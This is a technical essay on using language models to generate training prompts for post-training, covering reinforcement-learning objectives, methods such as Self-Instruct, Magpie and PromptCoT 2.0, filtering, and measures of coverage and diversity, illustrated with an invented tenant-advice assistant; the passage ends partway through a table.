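# Generating training prompts with a language model: coverage, narrowness and self-confirming data

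## Why a model is asked to write its own training prompts

A large language model acquires most of its general knowledge by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to be an assistant that can answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. Post-training uses prompts, which are inputs the model has to respond to, such as questions, instructions or described situations. At first, people wrote these prompts, or developers took them from records of real conversations. Language models now write many of them, and sometimes the model in training writes its own.

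Such material is usually called synthetic data, which Lambert defines in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training as any training data that an AI model generated at least in part. This definition covers model-written answers as well as model-written prompts, and the two are often used together. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its open models, has examples of both. For mathematics and science, the team kept its existing problem sets and had an outside model, Kimi K3, write new solutions. For charts, documents and other images, models also helped write new questions, and automated checks removed those that the image did not support.

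### What a prompt does in training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies pairs of prompts and good responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make each response more probable after its prompt. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in text. Training on pairs teaches it to answer instead. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, explains that the training code normally masks the prompt, so the algorithm measures error only on the response. The model therefore learns how to respond to such prompts, not how to write them. The same chapter advises developers to choose prompts that resemble the tasks the model will face, and says that around a million prompts are useful, after which returns fall off quickly.

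Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The target model (the model in training) writes its own responses to each prompt. Some procedure then gives every response a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a judge, another model that rates responses, or from a verifier, a check that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in robotics or games an action changes the situation that comes next, whereas in the standard set-up for language models the response ends the episode and the next situation is another prompt from the dataset.

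The developer's list of prompts therefore determines every situation the target model encounters during this kind of training. The lists can be short. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for fine-tuning but only about 10,000 prompts in its final reinforcement-learning stage.

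### The average in training and the average in use

Let q be the prompt distribution of the training set, so that q(x) is the share of training prompts of kind x. Let p be the distribution in real use. Write R(x) for the average reward that the model's responses earn on prompts of kind x. Reinforcement learning then tries to make this sum as large as possible:

training objective = Σₓ q(x) · [ R(x) − β · D(x) ]

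D(x) measures how far the model's responses to x have moved from those of the model that training started with. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.) The number β sets how heavily the algorithm penalises such movement, and the penalty is there to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective in the same form, up to a scaling constant. Users, however, experience a different average:

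performance in use = Σₓ p(x) · R(x)

Suppose that some kind of prompt x never occurs in training, so that q(x) = 0 and its term drops out of the objective. The model then gets no reward for a good response to x and no penalty for drift on x, because the algorithm computes both only on training prompts. The model's behaviour on x will still change, since the same parameters produce the responses to all prompts. The objective doesn't control that change, so whether it is an improvement depends on generalisation, the carrying-over of learned behaviour to inputs outside the training set.

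An invented example will illustrate the calculations throughout. A housing organisation wants an assistant that advises tenants. The requests the organisation receives fall into four kinds. A generator, the model that writes the training prompts, produces the same four kinds in different proportions when nobody specifies the mix.

| Kind of request | Share of real requests (p) | Share of generated prompts (q) | Generated prompts in a set of 10,000 |
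|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 60% | 80% | 8,000 |
| Rent and deposits | 30% | 19% | 1,900 |
| Eviction | 9% | 0.99% | 99 |
| Threats to safety | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

Suppose further training could either raise the average reward on repairs from 0.90 to 0.91 or raise the average reward on threats from 0.20 to 1.00. Under q, the small gain on repairs adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the objective, a hundred times as much as the large gain on threats, which adds 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008. In real use, the gain on repairs would add 0.006 and the gain on threats 0.008. These figures don't account for the far greater harm done by a bad answer to a tenant in danger than by a bad answer about a dripping tap.

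Reweighting is a partial remedy. If the developer knows p, the training code can count each prompt about threats a hundred times, which in theory restores the correct average. But the model would then learn how to handle every kind of threat from one message and its incidental details. Reweighting also can't help if the set has no such prompts. Even at a rate of 0.01%, about 37% of randomly drawn sets of 10,000 prompts would have none.

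### What changing the prompt set does to the model

Clay and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, studied this objective in August 2026 by varying the starting model, the reward and the prompt set in small controlled experiments. They trained one version of the Qwen2.5 model on a single competition mathematics problem, which it had solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. The rate rose to 10.2% with a reward for the correct final answer only, and to 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps. When they had first trained the model to suppress the correct answer, neither reward brought it back. A model learns very little from a right-or-wrong reward on a prompt it almost never gets right, so a prompt's value depends on the model being trained on it. The partial-credit scheme was idealised, built by hand around one problem with a known answer.

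To study the prompt set itself, the researchers replaced the reward with a random number between 0 and 1. This reward contains no information about quality, so differences between runs on the same model cannot come from a better or worse scoring rule. The researchers compared a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts with a broad set of 10,000 mixed prompts.

They ran the test on OLMo 3, an open model, starting from a checkpoint that had already been fine-tuned. The broad set damaged the model generally, and at around step 400 its scores collapsed on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and IFEval (tests of following explicit instructions). The narrow set mostly damaged performance in the field its prompts came from. GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while MMLU fell only from about 65% to 62% and IFEval from about 79% to 77%.

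On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with strong prior training in mathematics, the narrow set raised mathematics scores, as earlier work on random rewards had reported. The broad set, which for this model consisted of real user conversations, brought little gain on the MATH benchmark and worse results on AMC, another mathematics benchmark. Clay and colleagues' explanation is that a model samples its favoured responses most often, so those responses also receive the most rewards by chance. On a narrow set, this strengthens the model's existing habits, which can help or hurt depending on whether those habits are good. On a broad set, the random rewards push the model in many different directions, and its preferences fade.

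One weakness of the comparison is that the narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so the model saw each prompt far more often. Clay and colleagues acknowledge the repetition and regard it as part of the mechanism, but their design cannot separate the effects of breadth and size. Results from random rewards also don't show whether broad prompts are better when the reward works. The experiments support the more limited claim that the prompt set strongly affects which abilities training changes. This gives some reason to doubt that training the tenant assistant on ten thousand repair requests would much improve its advice on eviction.

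When the reward works, the choice of prompts can matter much less. In *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, a small Qwen model averaged 41.47% on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on one set of problems and 42.83% after training on a larger, more varied set. Both sets targeted similar skills, so the 1.4-point gap is little evidence of what happens when a whole kind of request is missing.

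### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is the share of situations important in real use that the training prompts represent. Diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another, whether or not they match real use. The literature does not always separate the two. For example, *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) informally describes diversity as the "self-similarity" or "coverage" of data.

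For the tenant assistant the difference is plain enough. A generator could write ten thousand repair requests about boilers, mould, lifts and broken locks, in many tones of voice and with realistic spelling mistakes. That set would be very diverse and would cover one of the four kinds. A set that included all four kinds, each in a single stock phrasing, would cover the kinds and still leave the model unprepared for the way frightened or angry people write. There is a practical difference too. Anyone holding the prompts can estimate their diversity, whereas coverage requires some knowledge of what users will ask and a decision about what matters. Frequency alone does not settle that decision, as the 1% of threats shows. (Formal measures of both come later.)

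Havrilla and colleagues concluded from their survey that the quality of training data matters most for performance on inputs like those in training, while diversity matters most for performance on inputs that differ from them. They also found that quality and diversity often trade off, so a developer who keeps only the cleanest prompts may be discarding the unusual ones.

A well-known worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output narrows the data until rare facts and styles disappear. Lambert calls this worry outdated because developers mostly avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using several models as sources, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. He may well be right about collapse over many rounds of training. The tenant figures show a different failure, in which a generator leaves out threats the first time it writes a prompt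 set, and filtering cannot add the missing prompts.

### The reasons for generating prompts

Developers use models to write prompts, despite the distortions a generator's habits can introduce, mainly because models are cheaper and faster than paid writers. Lambert estimates that a human preference label, a judgement of which of two responses is better, costs between $1 and more than $10 per prompt, while a model's label costs under one cent. These estimates don't cover writing prompts, but the labour is similar in kind. Datasets have also grown, from the 52,000 prompts of Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to 1.2 million in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. A team that can generate a new set overnight can also try ten versions of it, which no team of paid writers could match. Early models were too unreliable for this work, and by Lambert's account synthetic data became useful in post-training only with GPT-4-class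 models.

Privacy is another reason. The housing organisation's records contain names, addresses, debts and accusations against landlords, and the tenants who wrote them weren't writing to train a model. Invented requests avoid most of these privacy problems, as long as the generator does not copy details from real messages shown to it as examples.

Hard problems are also in short supply. Once a model solves a problem every time, all its responses earn the same reward, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring one over another. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and people who can write harder ones are scarce and expensive. Generating problems with a model helps only up to a point, because someone or something has to supply the right answer. Lambert observes that synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people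 remain essential at the limit of what models can do.

Records of real use also contain few of the cases that developers worry about most. If the organisation has logged 2,000 requests, about 20 of them concern threats, too few to show the range of such messages. Collecting more would mean waiting for more tenants to be in danger. A generator can write a thousand variations in an afternoon, but someone has to ask for them, because without that instruction only one in ten thousand of its prompts concerns a threat.

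Finally, a new product, tool, language or kind of task has no records at all. Much recent work on agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, is in this position. The Nemotron team remarks that ordinary training text contains almost no agent interactions. Without records, p is unknown, and the developer has to start from a guess about what users will do. The generator often supplies much of that guess.

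The generator and the target can be different models. A large general model might write the tenants' requests, a smaller one might learn to answer them, and a third might judge the answers. In practice, according to Lambert's lecture, developers use one model for many of these jobs: writing prompts from seed examples (as in the early method Self-Instruct), altering existing prompts, answering them, and filtering or checking the answers. They do this partly for convenience. Lambert also notes, in discussing training signals, that developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. The target may therefore be the only capable generator available to them. Using one model in this way risks producing self-confirming data, in which the prompts, answers and tests all come from the same model and its errors are counted as successes.

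## How prompts are sampled, filtered and turned into training data

Most methods for generating prompts follow the same steps. The developer picks a generator, usually shows it some seed prompts, samples a large number of outputs, removes duplicates and bad prompts, and then gets a response or a checkable answer for each remaining prompt. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) set this pattern with GPT-3, and later methods mostly change one or two steps.

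### Self-Instruct

Wang's team used a base version of GPT-3, trained only to predict text, so their method relies on the model's ability to continue a list. The team and their labmates therefore wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. For every call, their program drew eight instructions from a pool, printed them as a numbered list and had GPT-3 continue from number nine. Generation stopped at number sixteen, so each call could produce up to seven new instructions. GPT-3's output went back into the pool, and the team used two of these generated instructions alongside six human-written ones in each prompt to increase variety.

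Many instructions also need an input, such as a sentence to check for grammar errors. GPT-3 wrote the inputs and answers in separate calls. When it wrote the input first for the grammar task, it produced mostly grammatical sentences, with few errors to find. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues reversed the order and had GPT-3 name a label before writing an input to fit it, so that every label got some inputs.

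The program used ROUGE-L to compare each new instruction with everything already in the pool. ROUGE-L is a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The program rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one. This kind of filter removes repeated wording but does little about repeated content. Two messages from the tenant example, "My landlord will not repair the boiler" and "My landlord will not return the deposit", share five of their seven words in order, which gives a score of 0.71, so the filter would reject the second as a duplicate. It would keep "There has been no heating for a week", which shares no words with the boiler message, although both are repair requests.

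The final set had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and cost about $600 to generate. GPT-3 was evidently much better at writing prompts than at answering them. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. All three parts were sound in 54% of the sample.

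Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set. Its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 scored 37.9 after training on T0's data, a public collection from human-written sources, and OpenAI's first InstructGPT model scored 40.8. The team also wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email and programming, and rated the responses themselves. Their fine-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT on these instructions.

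The rise from 6.8 is less impressive than it looks, because a good part of it probably came from the model just learning to give an answer and end it. Untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. The effect of more data fits this explanation. Improvement levelled off after some hundreds of instructions on the 119 language tasks, and nearly levelled off after 16,000 on the practical ones.

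### Choosing the generator and the seeds

A developer can generate prompts with a base model or an instruction-tuned one, which has already been post-trained as an assistant. A tuned model can follow detailed directions about what to write, while a base model needs examples to imitate but has not been trained towards one assistant style. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared mathematics and science questions written by base and tuned versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B. At this scale, and before any filtering, the choice of generator hardly mattered. When the base version supplied the answers for every set, training on the base model's questions led to an average score of 42.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for the tuned model's questions, or 42.5% when the tuned model reasoned before writing them.

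Seed prompts let the developer control topic, format and difficulty. They also constrain the output, because a model that imitates examples tends to stay close to them. Developers can also select seeds instead of drawing them all at random. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o writes each new question from five ordinary examples and one question selected with the help of the model being trained.

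A model can also rewrite seeds. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model makes existing instructions more complex step by step. A tenant's question about a broken boiler might become one about a boiler, withheld rent and a threat of eviction. Human evaluators preferred the evolved instructions to human-written ones. A later comparison was less favourable. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on several public datasets and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of a reference model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. With a correction for length, the version trained on Evol-Instruct data won 8.5% of the time, against 14.6% for the version trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The datasets differed in size and in the models that had written the responses, so this doesn't show which prompts were better.

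Magpie generates prompts without seeds. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Xu and colleagues gave tuned Llama 3 models only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the models continued with a plausible user message. A second call produced the response. The researchers collected 3 million prompt-response pairs from the 8B model, at about $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70B model, at about $1.10 per thousand.

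This works even though fine-tuning normally gives a model no direct practice in writing prompts. Xu and colleagues suspect that models retain an implicit memory of the prompts they saw. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) supports this with evidence that the same technique yields text resembling the model's actual post-training examples. A method without seeds may therefore still depend on human-written prompts in the generator's training data.

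To compare the methods fairly, Xu and colleagues had the same 8B model produce 100,000 examples by Magpie and 100,000 by Self-Instruct. The model trained on the Magpie data won 20.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 7.2% for the model trained on the Self-Instruct data. The researchers attribute the gap to the seeds, whose patterns dominated the Self-Instruct prompts. Response style may also have contributed, since answers in the original Self-Instruct data averaged only 19 words.

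Without seeds, the generator's default mix of prompts becomes the training mix. Over half of the prompts from the 70B model asked for information, and few involved mathematics or reasoning. A model trained on 300,000 of them scored 47.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Meta's own tuned version scored 71.7%. Xu and colleagues then added 150,000 prompts in mathematics, code and reasoning, generated by placing a description of the subject before the user's turn. The score rose to 63.1%, but this remedy works only for gaps that the developer already knows about.

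### Sampling the prompts

Asking for a list of prompts in each call takes little compute, and the model can avoid repeating earlier items because they are in its context. Prompts from other calls are not. Writing one prompt per call takes more compute, but it leaves room for planning and lets the program supply new examples each time. Yu and colleagues ask for one prompt per call and supply two seeds. For general instructions, they draw both seeds from the same category, since combining a storytelling request with a coding request could produce an unnatural prompt.

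The developer also sets the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable words. At temperature T, each word's chance of being chosen is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the tenant generator chose the kind of request in a single step, and that its usual mix corresponds to temperature 1. At 1.2, the share of threats to safety would rise from 0.01% to 0.042%, or about four prompts in a set of 10,000, which is still far below the real share. At 0.7, it would fall to roughly one in 400,000.

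Self-Instruct sampled its instructions at a temperature of 0.7 and chose each word from only the most probable words that together made up half of the total probability. Most of its variety therefore had to come from the changing examples and from a penalty on words the model had already used. Xu and colleagues used higher temperatures, from 1.0 to 1.25, and found that raising the temperature made the prompts more varied and more difficult but slightly lowered their quality.

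### Filtering for duplicates and quality

Newer filters compare meaning as well as wording. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the program measures the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. This method could identify the boiler and heating messages as related. The number of prompts removed depends on the distance threshold. Magpie's standard filters only require a distance above zero, so they remove only exact or nearly exact repeats.

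Quality filtering usually relies on a judge model. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate every prompt for clarity and difficulty, and used a separate model to score the responses. Most of their filters then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest responses among those that passed. Filtering the 70B model's data this way raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.1%. None of the six filter combinations they tried was best on every benchmark.

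In a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the lowest score becomes the prompt's score, on the assumption that an unclear prompt will draw at least one bad response. Yu and colleagues found that applying a single cut-off to the whole set changed the mix of topics, because reward scores differ by topic. They instead generated 32 prompts from each pair of seeds and kept the best one, which preserved the mix. The same problem could easily arise with the tenant data. If responses to frightened or confused messages tend to score lower, a general quality filter will remove those messages first.

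For questions with a definite answer, Yu and colleagues filter by agreement. The generator writes a question together with its answer. The model then solves the question several times without seeing that answer, and the program discards the question if the most common solution differs from it. This removed 2,074 of 5,000 questions and raised the average benchmark score of the trained model from 53.0% to 57.2%. Keeping questions merely because at least half of the solutions agreed with one another gave 55.1%. (Agreement is not proof of correctness, a problem that a later section examines.)

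### Planning before writing

Self-Instruct showed the model examples and asked for something new. CoT-Self-Instruct adds chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final output. For general instructions, Yu and colleagues ask the model to list what two seed prompts have in common, plan a similar prompt and then write it. For reasoning questions, the model also works out the solution while it writes the question.

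They tested the general prompts by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences among its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. GPT-4 models then judged the trained model's responses on two benchmarks.

| Source of prompts | Average win rate, unfiltered | Average win rate with RIP |
|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9% | 54.7% |

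This comparison is fairly clean because no stronger model wrote responses for the generated prompts. The planning instructions also matter. When the template asked only for some reasoning before the new prompt, the unfiltered result was 46.6%, slightly below ordinary Self-Instruct. However, the generated prompts were more complex and drew longer responses, which judges tend to favour, although the training included a correction for length.

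On reasoning, filtered synthetic questions beat human-written ones by a wider margin. Yu and colleagues began with 893 difficult questions from an existing collection, s1k. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B wrote the synthetic questions and their answers, and the base version was trained by reinforcement learning. Training on the human questions, with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, gave an average of 44.6%. Training on 2,926 filtered synthetic questions gave 57.2%, and training on 10,000 gave 58.7%.

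### PromptCoT 2.0

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, go further and train the generator to plan. Their subject is hard problems in mathematics and programming. The generator starts from a few concepts c, such as modular arithmetic and counting. It writes a rationale z, which sets out how a problem could combine them, and then the problem x itself. The probability of a problem is a sum over all the rationales that might lead to it:

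p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | z, c) · p(z | c)

Nobody can compute this sum, since the number of possible rationales is practically unlimited, and existing problems come without rationales. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for such hidden quantities, alternates between inferring the hidden part and using the result to improve the model.

Zhao and colleagues began with 9,221 programming problems and 6,365 mathematics problems from public collections, and had four large models annotate them with concepts and rationales. They used these annotations to start two models. One infers a rationale from a problem and its concepts, and the other generates a rationale and a problem from concepts alone. The loop then runs as follows:

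- In the expectation step, the inference model writes eight candidate rationales for a known problem. The program scores each by log p(x | z, c) + log p(z | c) and trains the inference model on the best one.
- In the maximisation step, the generator trains on the known problems together with the newly inferred rationales.

The first term of the score is high when the rationale makes the actual problem easy to predict. The second is high when the rationale follows naturally from the concepts, so that the generator could produce it without seeing the problem. Keeping only the best of eight rationales is cruder than the theory, which weights every rationale by its probability, and may favour typical rationales over unusual ones.

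The researchers used the trained generator to produce 4.77 million prompts, about three quarters of them in mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote all the responses. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this set raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 12.8% to 73.1%. Training on OpenMathReasoning, the largest set of human-written prompts in the comparison, gave 73.3%. That set had 4.92 million examples, with responses from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME, training on the generated set gave 65.6%, compared with 58.1% for OpenMathReasoning.

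For stronger models, Zhao and colleagues use a procedure they call self-play, although the model being trained does not write the problems. It attempts each problem eight times and learns to prefer its correct attempts to its incorrect ones. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 87.7% to 92.1%, while training on OpenMathReasoning, a human-written set, raised it to 87.9%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.4-point gain is little more than one extra problem. On HMMT, a harder competition, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 55.5% to 66.5% with self-play and to 56.8% with OpenMathReasoning.

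The self-play training sets mixed generated prompts with prompts from existing collections, so the results don't compare purely generated prompts with human ones. Generated prompts made up 67% of the set for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues present self-play as a way to improve without a stronger teacher, yet larger models supplied the reference answers to the generated mathematics problems by majority vote. Developers rarely report the share of generated prompts. Zhao and colleagues note that prompt synthesis has contributed to recent models, including the Qwen3 family, but that developers disclose few technical details.

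PromptCoT 2.0 also argues that its problems are harder than those in other datasets. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct matched the reference answer on 18.5% of a sample of these problems, compared with 21.3% to 32.3% for four other datasets. However, the reference answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, and wrong references or badly posed problems would also lower the match rate.

### Better prompts or a better teacher

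A generated dataset often differs from a human-written one both in its prompts and in the model that answered them (the teacher), so a gain may come from the teacher's responses rather than from the prompts. Several of the papers include experiments that keep the prompts fixed and change only the source of the answers.

| Prompts | Original source of answers | Replacement | Effect on the trained model |
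|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | InstructGPT (third version) | 10% better in human ratings |
| Magpie, 300,000 prompts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 22.7% to 15.0% on AlpacaEval 2 |
| OpenThoughts3, 1.2 million prompts | QwQ-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.6% to 52.3% on AIME 2024 |
| s1k, 893 human questions | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% to 43.8% on average |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, changing the response writer cut Magpie's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by a third, leaving it barely ahead of WildChat's 14.6%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that Magpie depends little on the response writer, though on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score fell only from 14.9% to 13.7%, still well above WildChat's 8.7%. The OpenThoughts3 result also shows that a larger teacher is not always better. GPT-OSS-120B has many more parameters than QwQ-32B, but its responses were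 less than half as long, and the student learned less from them.

This matters for PromptCoT 2.0, since GPT-OSS-120B answered its prompts too. With that same teacher, training on the PromptCoT 2.0 prompts gave 73.1% and training on the OpenThoughts3 prompts gave 52.3%, so a stronger teacher cannot explain the difference. However, the PromptCoT set was four times as large, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of prompt quality from that of quantity. Learning curves also favour PromptCoT 2.0 over the other datasets at equal sizes, which suggests that quantity is not the whole explanation.

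Yu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison by reducing each set to 893 questions and using the same model to answer both. With answers from the tuned Qwen3-4B, the generated questions scored 51.4% and the human ones 43.8%, before any filtering. With answers from the base model, the gap shrank to 41.9% against 40.4%. Most of the generated questions' advantage therefore depended on having a capable model answer them.

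Even in this comparison, the questions probably differ in difficulty as well as in who wrote them. The s1k questions were chosen for difficulty, and a model learns little from a problem it almost never solves. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes questions and solves them as it goes will tend to produce problems it can solve. Some of the remaining lead may therefore come from easier questions, and human-written questions of the same difficulty might do as well.

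## Measuring coverage and diversity

A benchmark score taken after training reveals that the training set lacks a kind of prompt only if the benchmark includes that kind. Developers can also examine the prompt set directly before training. They need a sample of real prompts to measure coverage, but they can measure diversity from the generated prompts alone. They can easily mistake a good diversity score for evidence of coverage.

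### Coverage

Suppose a developer has n training prompts, t₁ to tₙ, and a sample of m real prompts, u₁ to uₘ. Let d(u, t) be the distance between two prompts, usually the distance between their embeddings. For a chosen distance r, coverage is the share of real prompts that have at least one training prompt within r:

coverage(r) = (1/m) · (number of real prompts uⱼ for which minᵢ d(uⱼ, tᵢ) ≤ r)

The housing organisation could embed its 2,000 logged requests and the 10,000 generated ones, find the generated prompt closest to each logged request, and count how many of these matches fall within r. Its staff should also read the logged requests that have no close match, since these show what the generator left out.

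The result depends heavily on r. If r is large, a prompt about a late repair may count as covering a request about eviction, while if r is close to zero, almost no request will have a match. One way to choose r is to split the real requests at random into two halves and find the distance at which, say, 95% of the requests in one half have a neighbour in the other. The developer can then use that distance to measure the coverage of a generated sample the same size as one half. The sizes need to match because adding prompts can raise coverage but never lower it.

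A related measure avoids the cut-off. The facility location function, which Havrilla and colleagues list among measures of diversity, takes each text v in a background collection V, finds its most similar text in the training set T, and adds up these similarities:

F(T) = Σ_v max_t sim(v, t)

F is a graded measure of coverage if V is a sample of real prompts, but if V is a large pool of generated prompts, F only measures how well a selection represents the generator's output.

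Overall coverage can hide a serious gap. Threats to safety make up 1% of real tenant requests, so a training set that matches every other request would still score 99%. The developer therefore needs a separate coverage figure for each kind of request, or weights that reflect how much each kind matters. The sample of real requests must also be large enough to include rare kinds. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including no threats, in which case it could not show that the training set lacked them.

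A new product has no real requests to sample, so developers sometimes use simulated users, although these differ from real ones. Diversity measures don't need real requests. Havrilla and colleagues propose formally defining diversity as how close a dataset comes to being spread evenly over all possible samples, which requires no target task.

### Word overlap and average distance

One of the simplest diversity measures is self-BLEU. BLEU is a score for machine translation, based on how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against all the others in the set and takes the average:

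self-BLEU = (1/n) · Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all other prompts)

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the prompt's single words that occur in the other prompts, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The factor b lowers the score of texts shorter than their references. A high self-BLEU means low diversity.

The two messages that the ROUGE-L filter would treat as duplicates, "My landlord will not repair the boiler" and "My landlord will not return the deposit", share 5 of 7 words, 3 of 6 two-word sequences, 2 of 5 three-word sequences and 1 of 4 four-word sequences. This gives the pair a self-BLEU of 0.43. The boiler and heating messages score 0, the value for maximum diversity. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the set, because a larger set contains more matches for any short phrase.

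Embeddings allow a comparison of meaning. The most common measure of this type is the average distance between prompts:

average dissimilarity = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 − k(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

where k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the similarity of two prompts, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Its main weakness is that it flattens out. If a set consists of m equally common kinds of prompt, identical within each kind and entirely dissimilar between kinds, the average is 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

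Average dissimilarity can also hide duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared several models that generate molecules. One model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity because most pairs of its molecules had little in common. But its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and it ranked last on the measure the paper proposed.

### The Vendi score

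That measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many entirely different items a set effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between every pair of prompts, in which each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing K by n gives the normalised similarity matrix. The next step is to find the eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, which are numbers that describe its structure. When the prompts fall into clearly separate groups of near-identical texts, each large eigenvalue is roughly the share of prompts in one group. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they have a Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. The score is the exponential of that entropy:

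Vendi score = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Suppose a set has four prompts, two identical ones about a boiler and two identical ones about a deposit, and that the similarity between the two subjects is zero. The similarity matrix is:

```
K =  1  1  0  0
     1  1  0  0
     0  0  1  1
     0  0  1  1
```

The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and the exponential of log 2 is 2. The four prompts therefore count as two. Four identical prompts would score 1, and four entirely dissimilar prompts would score 4.

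Real texts usually give fractional scores. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions for the same image, measuring similarity by word overlap. Captions by five different people scored 4.88 on average, while those from a captioning model using a standard search for probable sentences scored about 3, the equivalent of about three distinct captions.

A Vendi score is meaningful only relative to its similarity function. If the function is very sensitive, every set looks diverse. With cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, however many prompts there are. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.81 for mathematics solutions that a model wrote for its own training and 10.95 for solutions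 from a stronger model. These two scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores in the hundreds from another study. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly, and recommend using the score with a measure of quality.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items, using both simulated data and Wikipedia sentences. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories a set has), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built five sets that differed only in that component and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in their known order.

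Average distance did well on the simulated data, but its correlation with the true order fell by about half on the Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The best measure overall was Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure. Its correlation averaged 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to one component alone, so a single score can't show which component has changed.

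The embedding model also affected the results. With one model, average distance was a weak measure of both variety and balance, while with another it was still weak on variety but strong on balance. An embedding built to capture writing style could not detect differences in subject. Style also matters for the tenant assistant, so the developer would need to measure it separately.

### A diverse set with a category missing

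The following table shows two of these measures for invented sets of 10,000 tenant prompts. It treats prompts about the same problem as identical and prompts about different problems as entirely dissimilar. In the first two rows, each kind of request counts as one problem.

| Set of 10,000 prompts | Prompts about threats | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's usual mix | 1 | 0.324 | 1.717 |
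| The same mix, with a repair request replacing the threat | 0 | 0.324 | 1.715 |
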